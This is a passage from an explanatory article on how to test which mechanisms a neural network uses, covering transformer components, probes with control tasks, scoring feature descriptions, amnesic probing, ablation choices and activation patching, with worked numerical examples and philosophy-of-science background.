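# How to test which mechanisms an AI system uses, from single components to the whole system

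## What it means to say that a model uses a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes, until its outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so engineers can read every weight and still not know how it works.

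*Mechanisms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) minimally defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. With neural networks, the phenomenon is usually a behaviour, such as a language model continuing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To claim that the model uses a certain mechanism is to say which parts are involved, what each one does, and that together they produce the answer. Such a claim can be false even when every part passes a test of its own, because a part may be able to do its job but never do it when the whole model runs.

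### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a typical layer changes the vector x at one position in two stages:

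x′ = x + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Each a is the output of one attention head, a component that moves information from other positions in the text to this one. The function m is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

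The plus signs matter for testing because they mean that every component adds its output to the same stream. A component in layer 20 can therefore read what a head in layer 3 wrote, but it may also be that no later component reads it.

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes for a particular input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input. Most tests of mechanisms record activations or overwrite them.

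The smallest obvious part of an MLP layer is the neuron, a single activation. Early work on image classifiers suggested that a neuron might stand for one visual attribute, such as red or a vertical edge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe how this view became less convincing as models grew. Many researchers now suppose that networks encode features "in superposition", spread over many neurons as almost perpendicular directions in the space of activations. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore hold more features than it has neurons, although the features interfere with each other somewhat.

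Researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network that carries information, such as a direction, and for what the information is about, such as France. Williams and colleagues ask them to keep the two senses apart. From here on, a component is any part of the network that someone can single out and change, from one neuron or feature direction up to a whole layer. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. A circuit for the capital question might contain a head that carries "France" to the end of the sentence and an MLP layer that turns it into "Paris".

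### Present, capable, relied on

Saying that a component "does" something can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that information is present in the component's output. Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and a component writes (0, 5) when the text mentions France and (0, −5) when it mentions Italy. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, can name the country every time from the sign of the second number. Now suppose that all later components read only the first number, which amounts to multiplying the vector by (1, 0). They get 1×0 + 0×5 = 0 for France and 1×0 + 0×(−5) = 0 for Italy, so the model's answer cannot depend on what the probe found, even though the probe is perfectly accurate.

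A stronger claim is that the component can perform the operation, but this doesn't show that the system uses it to do so. For example, neuroscientists had proposed that an enzyme called PKMζ maintains memories, and later experiments cast doubt on this. According to Miłkowski (2016), in *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms*, a compensatory mechanism that becomes active if PKMζ fails explains the later results. This backup can maintain a memory, but on this account an intact brain uses PKMζ. Miłkowski concludes more generally that factors sufficient for a capacity may play no part in the mechanism that actually produces it.

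The strongest claim is that the model relies on the component for this behaviour, meaning that the component is part of the mechanism that, running normally, produces the behaviour. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, illustrate the difference between carrying information and using it with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Neurons in V1 fire in patterns that correlate with edges in the scene, and that correlation is enough for the patterns to carry information. The visual system uses the information only to the extent that it makes a causal difference to other operations, as it does here when later visual areas process the edge signals further. The claim must specify the behaviour because an attention head that matters for naming capitals may contribute nothing to arithmetic.

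Showing that a component affects a model's behaviour does not establish what operation the component performs. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise many studies for stopping once they find such an effect. They give the example of factual recall. Researchers had located middle MLP layers that carry factual information in a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues showed that this location did not predict where editing a fact would succeed. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have assigned the layers the wrong operation because no one had spelled out the steps from question to answer.

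Spelling out the steps also distinguishes mechanisms that give the same outputs. For example, one pupil may know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56, while another adds seven eights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. If an explanation implies activations sᵢ at layer i, where the model has activations xᵢ, it is explanatorily faithful to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer, over a stated set of inputs. The definition sets no threshold for "closely". It also applies only to explanations precise enough to give values at each layer, which excludes a sentence such as "this head tracks the country".

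### How software engineers test parts and wholes

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before anyone studied the internals of transformers. They test at three levels. A unit test runs one component on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with its specification, which defines the correct outputs. An integration test connects components and checks that they work together. A system test runs the complete program and checks whether it does what its users need.

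In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that unit tests cannot suffice even for conventional programs. They describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One looks for the tag "[:weather:]", and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the end of the weather tag, and the reader sees a broken tag ending in a smiley. Both plugins work as their makers intended, but the weather plugin receives text that the smiley plugin has already altered.

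In ordinary code, such as a program that computes taxes, each module's output is right or wrong for the input it got. An engineer can therefore, at least in principle, trace an error to one module and repair it without making the whole program less correct. Learned components lack this property because engineers use machine learning where they cannot write down what a correct output is, and they settle for a model that is accurate on most of a sample.

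Kästner and colleagues take their main example from a study by Nushi and colleagues of a system that writes captions for images. The system chains three learned models: a detector lists the objects it sees with confidence scores, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences around those words, and a ranker picks one. For one picture, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender that was not there, though with low confidence. The language model had built an odd sentence around the word and placed it only 108th of 500. The ranker chose it anyway, so the error cannot be attributed to any single component.

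A second picture raises a more serious problem for anyone who tests components one at a time. It showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, and the system's caption put the bear on top of a computer, which was not in the picture. The investigators then gave the system a perfect detector output by deleting "computer" and raising the confidence of every object really present to 1.0. The new caption was worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. Kästner and colleagues tentatively suggest that raising "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0 led the system to choose a caption that mentioned glasses, and that the language model probably scored a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that improving a component can make the whole system worse. Kästner and colleagues add that a model may even learn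 to compensate for common mistakes in its inputs, in which case correcting them removes something it had adapted to.

They recommend integration tests that check each component's contribution when it runs alongside the others, for example a test that the weather plugin still works whatever other plugins are active. The advice also applies to transformers, but the captioning system's designers decided what each model was for, whereas an attention head comes with no specification. The investigator has to hypothesize what the head does and use that hypothesis as the specification. A test that checks a component against the hypothesis using only the component's own inputs and outputs can be called a modular test. A test of whether the component plays the hypothesized role while the whole model runs is an integration test. Interpretability researchers have no settled terms for these tests, so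 both names are working definitions.

### When a part belongs to a mechanism

Philosophers of science have asked the integration question in more general terms: which of the many things inside a system are parts of the mechanism for a given behaviour? The philosopher Carl Craver proposed an answer in 2007, drawn from the experiments that neuroscientists run. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it with the example of a tiny roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Many things inside the worm have nothing to do with backing up. A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML does. Under Craver's criterion, known as mutual manipulability, three conditions together suffice to show that the neuron is part of the mechanism:

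1. The neuron is a part of the worm.
2. Some change to the neuron's activity changes the worm's backing up.
3. Some change to the worm's backing up changes the neuron's activity.

An experimenter might meet the second condition by silencing the neuron and watching the worm, and the third by touching the worm and recording the neuron.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) criticize the account but acknowledge that it is widely accepted. Critics object to the third condition. Craver borrowed the notion of an ideal intervention from theories of causation, where an experimenter changes the cause and sees whether a separate effect follows. But a whole is not separate from its parts. The worm's movement consists partly of neural activity, so nobody can change the movement as a whole while initially leaving that activity untouched.

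Craver and colleagues concede that wholes do not cause changes in their own parts, and they revise the criterion. They now treat the behaviour as a process with an input (the touch) and an output (the movement), and "engaging the whole" means supplying the input. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the input and the output. They call this relation causal betweenness. The evidence for it comes from a matched pair of experiments, one that supplies the input and records the part, and one that changes the part and records the output.

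This version applies almost directly to a language model. An experimenter changes "France" to "Italy" in the prompt and checks whether the component's activation changes, then changes the component and checks whether the answer changes. The criterion requires both experiments because a component could pass either one without being part of the mechanism. The component in the two-number example would pass the first, since its activation follows the country, but fail the second. Another component might write the same vector on every input, and removing it might make the answer wrong because later layers depend on that vector. It would pass the second experiment while carrying no information about any country. Passing both experiments is sufficient for a component to count as part of the mechanism, but not necessary. Mechanisms can have built-in redundancy, as Craver and colleagues note, so a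 part that fails one of the experiments may still belong.

A pair of experiments shows where one part fits in a mechanism. Craver uses the term "mosaic unity" for how many such findings add up. Different fields study the same mechanism, and each adds constraints, as a tile adds to a picture. In a passage that Miłkowski quotes, Craver defines a constraint as a finding that narrows the range of plausible mechanisms or makes some of them more probable. His list includes where the parts are, how they connect, and the order and rate at which they act. In memory research, for example, physiologists found that synapses in the hippocampus can undergo a lasting change in strength, studies of patients with damage there linked the region to memory, and molecular biologists looked for the chemistry. A theory of memory storage had to fit the evidence from all three lines of research. A transformer's structure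 also imposes constraints. Within one pass through the layers, a head in layer 3 cannot use anything that layer 10 computes, so any account that requires it to do so can be ruled out without an experiment.

Miłkowski makes the idea more exact with a formal scheme borrowed from the philosopher Paul Thagard. He treats constraints as relations between scientific descriptions, so methodological rules can count alongside findings. A positive constraint links two claims that support each other, and it is satisfied when both are accepted or both are rejected. A negative constraint links two claims that conflict, and it is satisfied when one is accepted and the other rejected. Each constraint has a weight, and the task is to sort the claims into accepted and rejected so as to maximise W, the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

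Suppose claim A is "head H supplies the country name to MLP layer M", claim B is "M turns country names into capitals", and claim C is "M does not read what H writes". Let A and B support each other with weight 1, and let A and C conflict with weight 3. Accepting all three claims gives W = 1, and accepting only A gives W = 3. Accepting A and B while rejecting C gives the maximum, W = 4. Accepting C while rejecting A and B also gives W = 4, because swapping the accepted and rejected claims never changes W. Agreement among descriptions therefore cannot determine on its own which of them are true. Some claims need experimental support, and here an experimenter would have to change what H writes and see whether M responds.

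Lack of contradiction is weaker still. Miłkowski examines an attempt to explain sexual orientation through mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another act. A brain-imaging study had found that activity in a region associated with these cells depended on whether pictures matched the viewer's preferred sex. The explanation is consistent with the existence of mirror neurons. But mirror neurons fire at the sight of actions in general, so they cannot explain why one person responds to men and another to women, and the theory of mirror neurons does not constrain the theory of orientation. Two accounts of different parts of a language model can likewise be compatible without either constraining the other.

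### Entangled networks

This account assumes that a system divides into parts that each have a function. Weiskopf, in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, doubts that the brain divides this way. On his reading, mechanistic integration requires localisation, meaning that each function in a psychological model corresponds to its own well-defined piece of brain, with little or no overlap. He cites reviews of brain imaging that suggest otherwise. In one review of 35 studies, each task involved an average of 3.3 cortical areas, and each area took part in an average of 3.4 tasks. Another review, of 135 tasks, found an average of nearly six areas per task, and 93 per cent of the regions on the left side served tasks in more than one category. What a region does may also depend on which other regions are active with it.

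If two functions share a region, one local intervention can disturb both, so its result doesn't isolate either. Weiskopf still holds that psychological and neural models can each describe real causal structure, even if their elements don't map simply onto each other, provided that manipulating those elements has systematic and specific effects.

A milder objection accepts that there are mechanisms but denies that models of them fit together neatly. On this view, a psychological model may divide the system differently from a neural one, or may describe a mechanism without dividing it into components. Scientists can then expect integration that is less even and less complete than the image of a mosaic suggests.

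Mechanists reply that they never required such distinct parts. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not require parts to be separable, and it allows parts without clear locations. Craver and colleagues say that the stages of a mechanism may look more like "a rope of densely entwined fibers" than like a chain. Boone and Piccinini add that a psychological model that leaves out neural detail can still be a sketch or deliberate simplification of a mechanism, so being abstract does not make it a rival kind of explanation.

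The imaging figures are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. They record which regions are active during a task, but an active region may contribute nothing to the result. In the terms used earlier, this is evidence near the level of presence. However, the definition in the mechanists' reply allows parts to be entwined, so it doesn't help an experimenter decide which part to intervene on.

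Superposition raises the same difficulty in neural networks, where one neuron can take part in many features. Researchers look for better components, often by training sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into separate features. The number of features and how fine-grained they are depend on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues conclude that there may be no single true way to divide a network, and they would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, arguing that a model's internal structure determines one ideal explanation of its behaviour. An experimenter can leave that dispute open, because a test only needs a component that someone can single out and change. The result then holds for that component under that division of the network.

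### Three integration constraints

For testing, a claim about a part must meet three conditions to fit the whole. We group them under the working term "integration constraint" for convenience, but the grouping is not an established one.

| Constraint | What it requires | How a part can fail | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | In the running model, the part receives the kind of input on which someone tested it | The weather plugin works on the original post and gets an altered one | Record what reaches the part on ordinary text, and repeat the modular test on those recordings |
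| Outputs | Later parts read what the part writes, and the behaviour depends on it | The second number in the two-number stream, which a probe can read and the model ignores | Overwrite the part's activation in the running model and measure the change in the answer |
| Joint fit | The accounts of all the parts hold when combined | The corrected detector that made the caption worse | Run the claimed parts together without the rest, or replace several parts at once by their explanations |

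A modular test on inputs that the experimenter invented shows at most what a part can do, and it doesn't settle any of the three constraints. Overwriting a part's activation gives evidence about how the part affects the model's outputs, but it can't by itself show what operation the part performs. Researchers call this overwriting ablation when the new value carries no information about the current input.

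Joint fit is the hardest of the three to achieve, because small errors accumulate. If a circuit has ten parts, the account of each part is right on 95 per cent of inputs, and the errors are independent, then all ten accounts are right together on only about 60 per cent of inputs (0.95¹⁰). Real errors are rarely independent. The combined figure is higher when the errors fall on the same inputs. When one part normally compensates for another's mistakes, as in the captioning system, the ten separate scores are a poor guide to how the combination will behave.

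## Testing a component on its own

A modular test usually comes first because it is cheap: the investigator records activations while the model reads text, and changes nothing in the model. (A published protocol called "mechanistic unit tests" sounds similar but intervenes on the running model.)

Suppose the claim is that a certain feature detects mentions of France. Testing it takes four steps:

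1. Write down the claimed function, the inputs it covers, the output it predicts and the pass mark. Here the feature should exceed a stated activation on English news passages that mention France, and stay below it on all others.
2. Collect passages of both kinds, including near misses such as passages about Belgium. None should come from the set that suggested the claim.
3. Record the feature's activation on every passage and score how well it matches the prediction.
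4. Score a baseline in the same way, such as a random direction in the same layer.

There is no standard pass mark, so the investigator should choose one before seeing any scores. The test includes a baseline because people find patterns easily. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that the inputs that activate a direction most strongly often suggest a plausible meaning, even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. It also cites a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on the dataset the examples came from.

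### Probes and control tasks

Investigators often start with a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and look for activations that encode it, usually with a probe. A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes Ah + b, which gives one score per label. A and b are learned from labelled examples. With enough examples, a flexible probe can learn the task by itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the model.

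In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect when a probe memorises labels instead of reading information the language model has encoded. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always carry tag 17. The language model cannot have encoded these labels because they were invented after it was trained. A probe can therefore succeed on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

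Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). One possible reason is that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

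*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best possible model of the control task only memorises each word's label, so the task doesn't resemble language much. Selectivity is better read as a check against one shortcut, memorising words, than as a general measure of probe quality.

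Probes can exploit different shortcuts in different data, so the control has to suit the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

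### Scoring a written description

For a feature with a written description, two numbers matter. Precision is the share of the inputs activating the feature that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the inputs containing the concept that activate the feature. Suppose 10,000 passages give these invented counts for the France feature:

| | Mentions France | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
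| Feature active | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 152 | 9,798 | 9,950 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 50 passages that activate the feature, 48 mention France, so precision is 96 per cent. But 200 passages mention France, so recall is only 24 per cent. Perhaps the feature responds to French cooking, and the two activating passages that don't mention France are Belgian recipes. Someone who looks only at the 25 passages with the highest activations may well find that they all mention France and conclude that the description is perfect, because that sample can't include the 152 passages that mention France without activating the feature.

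Adding 25 random passages often doesn't help, because only 1.52 per cent of all passages are misses and a random 25 will contain none about two times in three. Plain accuracy is also misleading. The description is right on 9,846 passages, or 98.5 per cent, but a feature that never activated would score 98 per cent. Measures that ignore the 9,798 passages with neither the concept nor an active feature show the problem more clearly. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, is 0.38. Intersection over union (IoU), the number of passages with both the concept and an active feature divided by the number with either, is 48/202, or 0.24.

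Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this trouble is widespread. They wrote 19 existing evaluation methods in one mathematical form, which compares a list of activations with a list of concept labels, and then ran two sanity checks on 18 scores. Both checks start from a neuron with a correct description. The Missing Labels Test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too general. Either change makes the description worse, so a usable score should fall. To pass, a score had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones.

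The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell, averaged over vision and language models. "Precision" and "recall" have the same meaning here as in the France example. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as a predictor of the neuron.

| Score | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
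| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |

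Perhaps the most common way to test a description of a component is to ask people whether the inputs that activate it most fit the description. This measures only precision, so the score never falls when the description becomes too general. For example, "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to pets.

Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one input out of 10,000, doubling its labels adds one error per 10,000 and lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9999, too small a change to notice. On simulated neurons that activated on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except precision alone passed the Extra Labels Test. But sparse autoencoder features activate rarely by design, so the failing scores are least reliable on the components researchers now describe most often.

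Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation had the highest result, 0.88, compared with 0.72 for accuracy. Correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs, a common choice for language models, reached 0.66. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as plain correlation, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

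Even an excellent score covers only what makes a neuron activate, not how its activity affects the rest of the model. It is therefore far from enough to establish component equivalence, which requires that the explanation be able to replace the component.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

An attention head has no single activation to score, but an investigator can read part of its function directly from its weights. For vectors xᵢ and xⱼ at two positions in the text, the head computes:

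attention score from i to j = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The four W's are weight matrices, which don't depend on the text, and d is the number of entries in each of the vectors W_Q xᵢ and W_K xⱼ. The a's are the attention scores at position i, rescaled so that they are positive and add up to 1. W_Q and W_K together determine which positions the head attends to, while the product W_O W_V determines what the head adds to its output from each of those positions.

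To test the claim that a head copies country names, an investigator can take the vector e with which a country's token enters the model and compute U W_O W_V e, where U is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token. If the claim is right, the country's own name should get the highest score. If it does for 180 of 195 countries, the investigator still needs to run the same test on words that aren't countries, such as 200 common nouns. If only 12 of the nouns get the highest score in their own tests, the results still support the claim. If 185 do, the head copies whatever it attends to, and "country" is too narrow a description.

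This test is fast because it needs no text, but that also limits it. A head in layer 10 receives a residual stream that nine layers have added to, rather than the vector e, so the test may use inputs that the head never gets. Multiplying by U also captures only what Sharkey and colleagues call the direct effect on the output. If a later MLP layer processes what the head writes, the test misses that indirect effect, and the head's output may look like nonsense.

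### Decodable but not used

None of these tests shows that the model relies on the component. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to measure reliance by deleting a property from the model's activations and measuring the effect on its predictions. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

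"Amnesic Probing" tests the last layer of BERT by removing information from it and measuring how well BERT still predicts words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.3 for guessing. After that information was removed, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions gave 93.8. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while the random control cut it to 89.7. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word-prediction accuracy fell when the property was removed.

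The phrase result applies only when BERT's input includes the words it is predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered the score by 0.8 points, and the random control lowered it by 0.3, so BERT may use the information slightly. It may also use it in earlier layers.

The large drops also need careful interpretation. To erase grammatical dependency labels, the procedure removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, which leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction per label. With this method,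 deleting dependency labels lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent, while removing random directions barely changed it. BERT seems to use this information, but the original drop to 7 per cent greatly exaggerated how much. They did not retest the phrase markers.

Probing alone can point to the wrong layers, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in synthetic images. The model computes its answer from a special summary token. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vector at a single shape with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that vector with its counterpart from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet the same replacement could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively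 suggest that the summary token has already collected the information it needs by the final layers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the model's activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked these twice, by how much the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Over five repeats, the gap was smaller, with 10.5 per cent flipped for the shared features and 5.9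 per cent for the probe-only features, so the probe-only features also had some effect.

A null result after removing a probe's direction doesn't show that the model ignores the information the probe reads. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe separated true from false premises with 77 per cent accuracy at its best layer, but deleting its direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts. The model could still be using another copy of the information, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. Suppose a model stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), so a later component that reads the second copy is unaffected.

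In small models trained to track brackets and sequences of bits, Jiang deleted a probe's direction and then trained a new probe, which recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. In one pretrained model, deleting the single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 per cent, while deleting every direction from which a linear probe could read the property eliminated almost all of the accuracy. Random deletions of the same size did little harm. Anyone who tries to remove a property should therefore train a new probe on what remains before concluding that the model did not need that property.

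## Removing or swapping one component in the running model

Deleting a probe's direction is one case of a more general experiment, in which an investigator overwrites one activation while the model runs and sees whether the answer changes. This is the simplest integration test. Suppose the claim is that attention head H brings the country name to the end of "The capital of France is". The test takes five steps:

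1. Choose the behaviour metric. A common choice is the logit difference, the score of a right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Here it is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".
2. Write pairs of prompts that have the same length in tokens and differ only in the country, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Drop any pair that the model gets wrong.
3. Run the model on every prompt, recording the metric and the head's output.
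4. Run it again on one prompt of each pair and overwrite the head's output with another value. Later layers compute as usual from the changed value.
5. Measure how far the metric moved, and repeat over all pairs.

The logit difference is more informative than the model's top answer. An intervention that lowers it from 3.0 to 0.5 has a large effect, even though "Paris" still comes first. But the logit difference can also miss effects, because it doesn't change when an intervention lowers both scores equally.

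### What to put in the component's place

Ablations commonly replace an activation with one of three uninformative values. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input drawn at random.

These can give very different results. Suppose head H writes a single number z, which is 6 for France and 4 for Italy, and later layers add 3(z − 5) to the Paris–Rome difference. The head then contributes +3 on the France prompt and −3 on the Italy prompt. Ablating it on the France prompt, with the two countries equally common, gives:

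| Ablation | Value of z | Contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +3 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −15 | −18 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 | +3 or −3 | −3 on average |

Zero ablation makes the head look six times as important as mean ablation does. The head's output includes a constant 5 regardless of the country, and later layers have adapted to it. Zero ablation removes this constant and damages the answer, but that damage isn't evidence that the head carries country names.

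Mean ablation avoids this problem, but it sets the head's output to 5, a value the head never produces. If the later layers are more complicated than 3(z − 5), the model might react to 5 in a way that it never reacts to 4 or 6. Resample ablation uses only values that the head does produce, but it needs several draws per prompt.

The investigator also has to decide which inputs to average over or draw from. Averaging over questions about capitals removes information about the specific country but keeps any information the head encodes about the question's topic. Averaging over ordinary text removes both.

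### Copying activations between two prompts

Activation patching replaces the activation with its value on one particular other prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length account of deep learning theory, describes the standard form: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has the experimenter run a clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted input, on which it is absent or different, then copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. Here the France prompt is clean and the Italy prompt is corrupted. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the copied activation closes:

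normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the Paris–Rome difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after patching, the effect is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the difference, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The value falls below 0 if the patch moves the difference the wrong way, and rises above 1 if it overshoots the clean result. The ratio is unreliable when the two prompts give similar results. If their differences are 0.3 and 0.1, a shift of only 0.1 gives an effect of 0.5.

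Copying the head's clean activation into the corrupted run, sometimes called denoising, gives evidence about sufficiency. It shows how far that activation alone can restore the answer. Copying the corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, gives evidence about necessity, as does ablating the head in the clean run. Both show how much of the answer the model loses without the clean activation.

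Noising and denoising the same component can give different results. Suppose denoising head H closed three quarters of the gap, but noising it only lowers the metric from 3.0 to 2.5, an eighth of the gap. A second head may also supply the country name, so the model needs only one of them. If the model instead needs both heads at once, noising H lowers the metric a lot, but denoising H alone closes little of the gap.

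Both results also depend on the chosen pair. The France and Italy prompts are both about capitals, so a component that recognises questions about capitals has much the same activation on both, and patching it has almost no effect. Finding that component requires a pair about different properties, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is", and a metric that compares "Paris" with "the euro".

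A failed patch is weak evidence against a component. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists three possible reasons for failure: the copied value may not fit the rest of the corrupted run, other circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a direction spread over many activations. According to the book, the evidence for a component is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect recurs on examples held back from the search.

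Searching a whole model this way is expensive because every component needs its own run. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and testing each at 10 token positions takes 10,240 runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the metric

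This approximation needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients. It is accurate only where the metric changes roughly linearly between the two activations, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for finding candidates, which the investigator then checks by exact patching.

An average over many patches depends on which components and prompts are chosen. An average over the ten best heads, for example, measures something different from an average over all 1,024. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this choice explicit by defining the reported number as an average over a stated population of interventions.

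### Testing one connection

Path patching changes a head's output in the input to only one later component, whereas overwriting the output changes the input to all of them. Path patching is therefore the natural test of a claim such as "MLP layer M uses the output of head H".

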